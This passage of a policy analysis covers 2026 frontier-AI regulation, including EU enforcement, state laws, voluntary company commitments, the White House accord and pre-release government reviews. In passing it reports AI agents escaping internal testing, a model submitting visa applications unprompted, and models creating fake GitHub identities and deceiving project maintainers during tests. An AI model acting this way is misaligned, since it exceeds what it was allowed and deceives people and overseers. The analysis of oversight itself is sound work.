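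The Commission first used its power to request information on 24 August 2026, when the AI Office sent formal requests to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", implied. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had compelled access to a model, let alone restricted or withdrawn one.

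The powers came too late for the July hack. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Under the Code, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, so it could publish a blog post first and still meet the deadline.

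### Discipline without a queue

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, amended) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
| Who sets the safety standard | The developer | The developer | The Act in general terms; the developer in detail, subject to the Commission |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
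| Power to stop a release | None | None | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |

Supporters of these laws claim that they discipline companies without making them wait for approval. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* values the room California's law leaves for experiments. The supporters are right that companies don't have to wait. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without seeking official approval, and none of the three laws would have required it.

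There is less evidence that disclosure disciplines developers. Publishing a framework changes a company's behaviour only if somebody reads it, notices a breach and can impose consequences, whether in court, in lost customers or in departing staff. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the first two steps took a few days, but ten months later no public penalty has followed. The laws also discourage strict promises, because a developer with a strict and specific framework runs a greater legal risk than one that promises little. Customers or investors who reward strict promises could offset this, but it would be unwise to count on that with only a handful of competitors racing to release.

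Critics reply that companies set their own standards and that governments act only after release. Companies do set their own standards in California and New York, and they largely do in the EU too, until the Commission first rejects a company's judgement. The two states also act only after release, and they have no power over release at any stage. But the EU has shown that a legislature can give a regulator the power to stop a model without delaying every release.

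An approval rule that moved the state's decision forward to release would also have missed the incident that embarrassed California in July. OpenAI's agents got out during internal testing, and at least one of the models involved had not been released. Catching such an incident requires a duty that starts while the company is still training and testing the model. OpenAI, Newsom's advisers and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act have each now proposed one.

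## Voluntary commitments and how far companies keep them

Safety frameworks, outside testing and published reports on new models were company promises before California and the European Union wrote them into law. A promise can take effect the day a company makes it, and can cover matters no legislature has addressed. But the company can also change it, and can't be fined for doing so unless a law like SB 53 applies.

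### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, two months after Sam Altman suggested licensing to the Senate, the Biden White House announced eight commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The companies promised to test their models with internal and external red teams, share information about dangers with one another and governments, protect unreleased weights, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models can and can't do, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covering the same subjects came into force.

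The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. A company behind the leader could therefore keep releasing models that the promises did not cover. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's previous best. Neither version specified a test result that would stop a release.

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below them. Each also promised to publish a safety framework explaining this before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The signatories included xAI and China's Zhipu AI, and their number later rose to 20. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks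 in early 2025.

Anthropic published the first prominent safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These documents mostly work by "if-then" rules. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and tests for it. If a model has the ability, or the company can't rule it out, the company must put certain safeguards in place before release. The company chooses the ability, the test and the safeguards, and judges the result itself.

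### Scoring the White House promises

The best evidence on compliance comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 companies on each. For the promise on risks to society, for example, they asked separately whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company got a point if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. The researchers did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

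The average score was 53%, or about 16 points out of 30. OpenAI came first with 83% (25 points) and Apple last with 13% (4 points), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. On six of the eight promises, at least one company got full marks, so most were evidently possible to keep.

Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, averaging 17%. Across three questions, the 16 companies together earned 8 of a possible 48 points, and eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, earned none. This is worrying because nobody can take back stolen weights.

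However, a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some signatories largely don't develop models and had few weights to protect. The scores may also be too high, since the evidence came from the companies themselves. The 53% therefore measures how much the companies disclosed about what they did. Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell which of these steps the companies would have taken without the commitments.

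The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, had the six highest scores, and companies that signed early tended to do better than those that signed late. Peer pressure might explain this, but the members also have the most advanced models and the largest safety teams, so they had more to report.

### Promises weakened, missed and kept

Companies have changed their frameworks most when a promise was about to become burdensome. In May 2025 Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. It kept its promise to apply the stricter protections its policy prescribed, including filters that use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. But about a week before the release, it had narrowed its security standard for such models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

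In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to unilaterally stop training if its safeguards weren't ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. OpenAI had already added an exception for competitors' behavior to its framework in April 2025. It said it might relax its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but would first announce the change and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

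Other companies missed promises outright or argued about what they meant. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and said it would publish a revised version within three months, but took six. Companies that interpret their own promises can usually argue that they kept them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later, explaining that the release was experimental. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex in 2026 likewise depended on how it interpreted its own framework.

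The clearest failure concerned computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of what it had secured by then to a team working on the control of future, much more capable AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

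### When it pays to release first

Companies had reasons to keep most of these promises, even without a legal duty. Business customers don't want a supplier whose model leaks their data or breaks into someone's network. Researchers who care about safety can leave, as Leike did, and say publicly why. Governments buy AI and can favour suppliers they trust. A reasonable record of keeping promises also weakens the case for a strict law. But the risk of falling behind a competitor can outweigh all of these reasons.

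Suppose companies A and B each have a new model almost ready. Each can finish its safety tests or release at once. The market is worth $12 billion, and they split it evenly if they release at the same time. If only one releases at once, it gets $10 billion and the other gets $2 billion. Each untested release also costs both companies $2 billion, through accidents and public distrust of AI in general. Their profits, in billions of dollars, are then:

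| | B finishes its tests | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A finishes its tests** | A 6, B 6 | A 0, B 8 |
| **A releases at once** | A 8, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

If B tests, A gets 8 by releasing immediately and 6 by testing. If B releases immediately, A gets 2 by doing the same and 0 by testing. So A gains 2 by skipping the tests whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore release untested models and earn 2 each, when they could have earned 6 each by testing. The table leaves out harm to the public, which may be far greater than the companies' losses.

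More generally, releasing first brings a company an extra 4 in sales and costs it some amount c in harm to itself, so it pays whenever

c < 4

Here c is 2. A simple promise to test helps only if breaking it would cost the company more than another 2 in lost customers, staff and contracts. A company whose customers care greatly about reliability might face such a loss, but one that sells mainly to users who want the newest model probably wouldn't.

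A conditional promise can work better. Suppose A announces that it will test as long as B does, and will release as soon as B releases. B can believe this, because A would rather earn 2 than 0. If A can respond immediately, B's choice is between 6 for testing and 2 for starting a race, so B tests. If A needs time to respond, B enjoys its lead for a fraction f of the model's commercial life and earns

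8f + 2(1 − f) = 2 + 6f

That exceeds 6 when f is more than two-thirds, so the promise deters B only if A notices quickly and has a model ready to sell. It also does not deter a third company that never joined the arrangement, and once that company releases, A and B may both feel free to follow. OpenAI's 2025 exception has this weakness.

Noticing is difficult when the broken promise concerns testing inside the company. An outside verifier can help with that. If the verifier catches a skipped test with probability d, and being caught costs the company P, skipping the test stops paying when

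d × P > 2

If P is $5 billion, the verifier has to catch more than 40% of the skipped tests. If P is zero because the verifier's report stays private and nobody acts on it, even a verifier that catches every skipped test has no effect.

Real companies sometimes hold back when, according to the table, they shouldn't. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new model for research into more capable AI.

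Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of its length. A small effect is unsurprising, since other companies are still training their models and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. It illustrates how little one company's restraint can do about a danger that several companies are creating. The delay may still have been worthwhile, because six weeks of security work could make Anthropic's own model safer even if the rest of the industry doesn't slow down.

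### The accord of September 2026

A joint promise could do more than separate ones. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for artificial intelligence). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the executives: Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX.

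The text fits on one page, plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
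2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer directly addresses the summer's break-ins and, unlike California's incident rules, applies during training. But none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, sets a level of risk at which a company must hold back a model. In that respect, the accord is less demanding than the Seoul commitments.

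Zuckerberg came up with the idea and circulated the draft, according to press reports gathered in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea grew out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. The accord contains no penalties and originally had no timetable. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the executives agreed to it, but neither company signed. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments and were among the top six in the compliance study, so the accord lacks two companies with better records than Nvidia's, at least on protecting weights.

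Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Rivals have a motive to expose one another, but they can see what a competitor releases and not what it tested beforehand, so they are badly placed to police testing, which matters most here. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the companies can decide the scope and scale of their own oversight (*Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, 2026). The accord's wording supports him, because an auditor has nothing definite to check in a phrase like "robust internal controls" until the company defines it.

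### What stands behind the 31 December deadline

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. It includes the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries, and is due to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibilities (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Scott Kupor; Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence.

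The SI Force first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). Its leaders warned companies against "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action", which they said they would not tolerate. It adopted its charter on 15 October and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Michael is to build a system through which companies warn the government of breaches and other problems, and Clayton co-leads a working group on the accord. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

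The accord's first deadlines came in early December, after the SI Force met the six companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

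No law or published penalty applies to a company that hires no auditor by December 31. A company may well comply anyway, because the SI Force could embarrass it and the force's leaders have other powers. Ferguson's agency can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and Michael's department buys AI. But a company could hire an auditor on time and still learn nothing for a year.

The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the auditors are due a month before the internal standards they would presumably check. An auditor could use January to help write better standards, but it would later be judging its own work. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, which under the accord reports to the company's board. None of the December commitments requires anyone to publish the findings.

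In the payoff example, the accord may raise d, the chance of catching a skipped test, but has little effect on P, the penalty for being caught. The government could raise P by demanding the audit reports and acting on them. It would need experts to read them, but its testing body, CAISI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research by early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

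### Speed, expertise and easy revision

Defenders of voluntary standards can point out that Congress has debated frontier AI since 2023 without passing a licensing law. The White House obtained its first commitments two months after Altman's testimony, and the 2026 accord went from a dinner conversation to signatures in about a week. A modest promise now may protect the public better than a strict law in 2028, because the technology changes within months.

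But companies can sign a commitment quickly and still be slow to act on it. The accord had no dates for its first two months, and its auditors still have no date for finishing. The Seoul companies had nine months to write a framework, and by METR's count some missed that deadline. Speed is a bigger advantage when a company can keep its promise alone and at once, as Anthropic did when it delayed its training run, than when the promise requires new institutions, such as auditors with agreed standards.

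The argument from expertise has held up better. Companies worked out how to test for dangerous abilities and link the results to safeguards before any legislature required it. California's lawmakers and the drafters of the EU's Code of Practice then borrowed the idea of a published framework, and would have had much less to copy if regulation had come first. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and apply one approach across countries, without designing everything to minimise legal risk.

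The people who best understand a model's risks also have a conflict of interest, because they work for a company that gains from releasing it. Voluntary measures are also weak where companies have to act together. A standard for marking AI-generated images, for instance, is of limited use if half the industry ignores it, and one company's promise to follow it doesn't legally oblige others to do the same.

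Voluntary commitments are easy to revise, which is useful because early thresholds are often wrong. A company that finds a better test can adopt it the same week, without waiting for a legislature. But revisions can also weaken commitments. Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before it would have applied to a new model, and later removed its promise to stop training even if competitors did not. There may have been sound reasons for both changes, but when a company benefits from a change it makes to its own rules, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is fixing a mistake or backing out of a commitment. If companies published their reasons and then waited before weakening a rule, they would keep most of the flexibility and critics would have time to object.

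Wang and colleagues recommend that promises be precise, fit the company's business, and allow the public to check them, for example through a report six months after signing. The accord's commitments are imprecise, and they are the same for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for Anthropic. The accord could still improve on public checking if each company published a report at the end of March 2027, six months after the signing. The auditors should at least have started work by then, and the reports would cost very little compared with the audits.

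## The US government's voluntary review before release

The September accord leaves testing to the companies and the auditors they hire. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers can let federal agencies review a model before outside partners get it. The review is voluntary, but critics have argued since June that the leading companies have little real choice.

### What the order offers

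Section 3(b) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, describes a voluntary framework with three parts. Developers can ask whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model", which depends on a classified test of its cyber capabilities. They can give agencies access to a covered model for up to 30 days. They can also work with the government to choose trusted partners, organisations that get the model early partly so they can protect critical infrastructure. Section 2 directs CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to help operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get covered models where appropriate.

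The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to those partners, not to the public. If a company gave the agencies 30 days and then its partners another 30, it would release the model to the public 60 days after the agencies first saw it.

The agencies must respect conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. Even so, the Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-team results. It also warns that federal systems holding these details could attract attackers.

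The order does not specify what happens after the review. It sets no standard that a model must meet and does not require a company to act if the agencies find something alarming. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

That clause limits only what officials can do on the basis of section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws, including export controls, and gives companies no rights that they could enforce in court. A developer whose review dragged on for 50 days, or whose model leaked from a government computer, couldn't sue under the order, though it might have a claim under a separate agreement.

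### From 90 days to 30

The draft that Trump nearly signed in May had a longer window. IT Pro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* gave 90 days. According to techyes' *Trump ai executive order*, the New York Times reported a range of 14 to 90 days and described that version as voluntary too. Trump postponed the signing at the last minute because he worried the order could "get in the way" of competing with China.

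Lobbying may also have played a part. Tech Jack Solutions cites unconfirmed reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks appealed to Trump directly, and that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a 14-day window. It also describes the 90-day review as mandatory, which conflicts with the Times account. There is better evidence for Trump's worry about China than for who persuaded him.

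The length mattered because a review would use up part of a leading company's head start. If rivals catch up within six to twelve months, as Anthropic expected with Mythos, a 90-day review would take between a quarter and half of that lead, and a 30-day review between a twelfth and a sixth. But a shorter review gives testers less time, and the Congressional Research Service warns that 30 days may be too short to identify some risks.

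The administration presented the final version as limited. A statement quoted by PBS said, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," and warned that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation.

### From the standards institute to the security agencies

The government was already testing frontier models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to give it access to their major new models before and after release. NIST's testing centre, now called CAISI, runs the tests. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, four weeks before Trump signed the order.

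These agreements were also voluntary, and the first two did not provide for publishing the results. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI's evaluations focus on national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at biology might therefore fall outside the new review, although CAISI could still test it under the older agreements.

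The order gave the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, and left NIST with a consulting role. The NSA's director makes the final decision on which models qualify. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the new assessments may build on CAISI's.

The change makes sense for cyber risks. The NSA knows what foreign hackers can already do, which CAISI's testers may not, and it is used to guarding secrets. But the agency is poorly suited to explaining decisions to the public. Representative Lori Trahan, who has proposed a civilian regulator, said AI governance belongs where "it can be seen and questioned". Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the order's voluntary approach but called the NSA director's discretion a "dangerous precedent". The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that a developer can do little if it disagrees with the director, because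 the record is classified and the order defines no standard.

### The framework in use

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials briefed a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies present agreed to the arrangement. The White House has kept the text private, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who heard the briefings.

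*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites sources who told Axios that the framework covers closed models, but not open-weight ones, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework does not define state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risk. It has officials from several agencies share the review. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, the company limits its own employees' access, and detailed logs record who uses the model.

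Officials asked companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. A late review tests nearly the same model that customers will get, rather than an early version that further training might change. But it leaves little time to fix a serious problem, and the company's staff may already have used the model for weeks when it begins. The limits on employees start too late to cover that period, so they would not have stopped OpenAI's July break-in.

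Five weeks after the briefing, companies still had basic questions. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found that they didn't know how to approach the government, who would see their models, or exactly which models counted. One source said officials were in effect telling developers that they would know a frontier model when they made one. Firms that had missed the briefing knew even less, and Semafor reported industry concern that they might therefore stay out of the framework. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models were covered and access to the framework itself among the unknowns.

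Four cases between June and September give some idea of how reviews have worked. The first two came before the framework was finished.

| Model | The government's part | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Saw the model's capabilities before launch and asked for a limited preview | Opened it to selected partners on 26 June and to everyone on 9 July |
| 3.5 Flash Cyber (Google) | Had access before release | Disclosed that access on 21 July |
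| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Asked for no changes, according to OpenAI's president | Opened it to business users in its cyber programme on 3 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | Worked with Anthropic on widening access | Limited it at first to a set of US organisations |

Neither the companies nor the agencies have said how long any review took. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited preview, but officials had seen it before that, so the whole process took longer. Sam Altman said GPT-6 Astra's release had taken longer than he hoped (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). The review may have caused the delay, but so may OpenAI's own work on safeguards, since Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

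Officials' requests also varied from case to case. For GPT-5.6, they asked for fewer users at first, and OpenAI told them who its partners were. For Astra, they apparently asked for nothing. The review may have been light, or Astra's developer may have learned from GPT-5.6 what officials would object to and dealt with it beforehand.

No company has publicly refused a review, but this is weak evidence that companies are content with the arrangement. A company that declined would have little reason to announce it, and the government has not published a list of participants.

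### The request about British testers

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report summarised in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The institute, which the British government set up in 2023, had been testing leading companies' models before release under voluntary arrangements.

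A senior official gave Politico two reasons. The government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and the developers are "American companies". The first reason is serious when a model is good at finding software flaws, since each additional party with access is another possible source of a leak. That reason also fits the order, which gives the US government access before "other trusted partners", though the order doesn't specify whether those partners can include foreign governments.

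Anthropic appears to have complied. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was the second model in a month that Anthropic didn't submit to the institute. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to reach more partners at home and abroad.

The request had a drawback for safety. If American officials take the full 30 days with a nearly finished model and the company launches it immediately afterwards, the British institute has no time to test it before release. In cybersecurity tests that July, the institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the software platform GitHub and deceiving the maintainers of real projects. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safety filters, so testing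 can itself do harm, but the tests produced information that a developer would want before release.

By 11 October the administration had reversed itself and American developers could again share models with the institute early, according to a Telegraph report in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal came less than three weeks after the request became public. Officials had made and withdrawn the request without a formal order, and at least one company had apparently changed its plans while it was in effect.

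### Is it licensing in practice?

The order bans nothing, so it isn't strictly licensing. The claim that it amounts to licensing in practice depends on what a company expects to happen if it refuses the review.

A company compares the cost of a review with what the review gains it. Let c be the cost of delay and disclosure, and L the loss if the government later restricts the model. The chance of such a restriction is q₀ without a review and q₁ after one. Let b stand for everything else a company gains, such as security advice or goodwill with federal buyers. It accepts the review when

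(q₀ − q₁)L + b > c

Suppose a month's delay costs a company $400 million and a restriction would cost it $2 billion. If the review has no other benefit for the company, it accepts only if the review lowers the chance of a restriction by more than 20 percentage points. If the other benefits are worth more than $400 million, it accepts even if it doesn't fear a restriction. Critics in effect argue that companies take part out of fear, while the administration describes ordinary cooperation. Companies would accept under either explanation, so high participation can't show which one is right.

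There is good evidence that fear played some part. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company had to take them offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). But Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*).

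The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* interprets the export controls as an implicit threat to every other developer. The left-leaning think tank concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the order an involuntary system of preapproval. It mainly objects that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to pass. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also warns developers that officials can suspend their main products with little notice, under criteria the public has never seen.

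Government contracts add to the pressure to take part. The law firm Steptoe suggests that participating companies may get faster procurement or less attention from regulators. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source says the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Anthropic had reason to know the possible consequences of losing the government's favor, because the Defense Department had been trying since February to label it a supply-chain risk.

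The government may have the most influence over the choice of trusted partners. In July two people told CNBC that the administration was deciding who could use new models, and one said that future early releases would need its explicit approval of each partner. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (CNBC, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). If CNBC's sources are right, officials have gone beyond the order, which lets companies "collaborate" with the government on the selection. Officials could abuse such a power, according to the Center for American Progress, for example by letting one political party have a powerful model before an election but not its opponent.

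The case against the licensing label is also strong. A developer has no duty to submit a model, and the order gives the agencies no power to refuse one. The framework does not cover developers of open-weight models, however capable their models are. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system without statutory authority, and that courts would quickly stop a system that lacked it.

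That argument works better against a formal system than against informal pressure. A court can strike down a permit rule, but a company that agrees to a request has no ruling to challenge. To get one, it would probably have to refuse, release its model, and wait for the government to use a power such as export controls, and few companies would risk a flagship product that way.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order rules out an "FDA for AI" while building the benchmark such an agency would need. A benchmark is also useful under a voluntary system, so building one doesn't prove that the government intends to require licenses. But the benchmark would make a later move to mandatory review much easier.

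"Licensing in practice" seems to fairly describe what OpenAI faced in June and July, when officials influenced who got its model and when, and refusing looked dangerous. The phrase is too strong for the framework as a whole, since officials asked for no changes to Astra and many developers remain outside the process. The government's response to a company that released a closed frontier model without a review would be better evidence. If the government did nothing, the critics' case would be much weaker.

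A developer that completes the voluntary review gets no permit, and the government can still restrict its model the next day. In this respect, companies that take part are worse off than they would be under a licensing system, which would tell them what they had to prove and give them a permit to show if officials later changed their minds.

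## Government orders and requests aimed at single models

Anthropic let US officials test the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 before it released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and a sister model, Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. In each case officials dealt with one company's models, and the company had no general rule from which to predict what would happen.

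### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying system. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, and released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved Fable 5's release. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says only that Anthropic told officials its plans several times and they didn't object.

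*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the order to Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, adding that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models worried him. According to Axios, at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

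Officials already had doubts about Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. The Amazon report may therefore have triggered the order without being the only reason for it.

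Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said Anthropic was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., requiring Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

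The order did not restrict American users. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off access for all users.

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, said that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had then reluctantly imposed the controls (Fortune, 2026). In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but he gave no evidence for it.

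Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the weakness narrow and said other public models could do the same things. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would in effect stop all new frontier releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of how serious the weakness was. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including smaller models of its own and China's Kimi K2.7, could match the most worrying result in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. Officials may have had classified evidence about who was trying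 to use the models, which would matter more to a military-intelligence case than the weakness itself. The two accounts of whether Amodei refused to act are easier to reconcile. Anthropic argued that there was little to fix, and officials could have taken that as a refusal.

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June, but the talks had stalled by the next day. On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. The new letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), exempted Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but restoring it first makes sense if the concern was who would use it, since the government had vetted everyone on the list.

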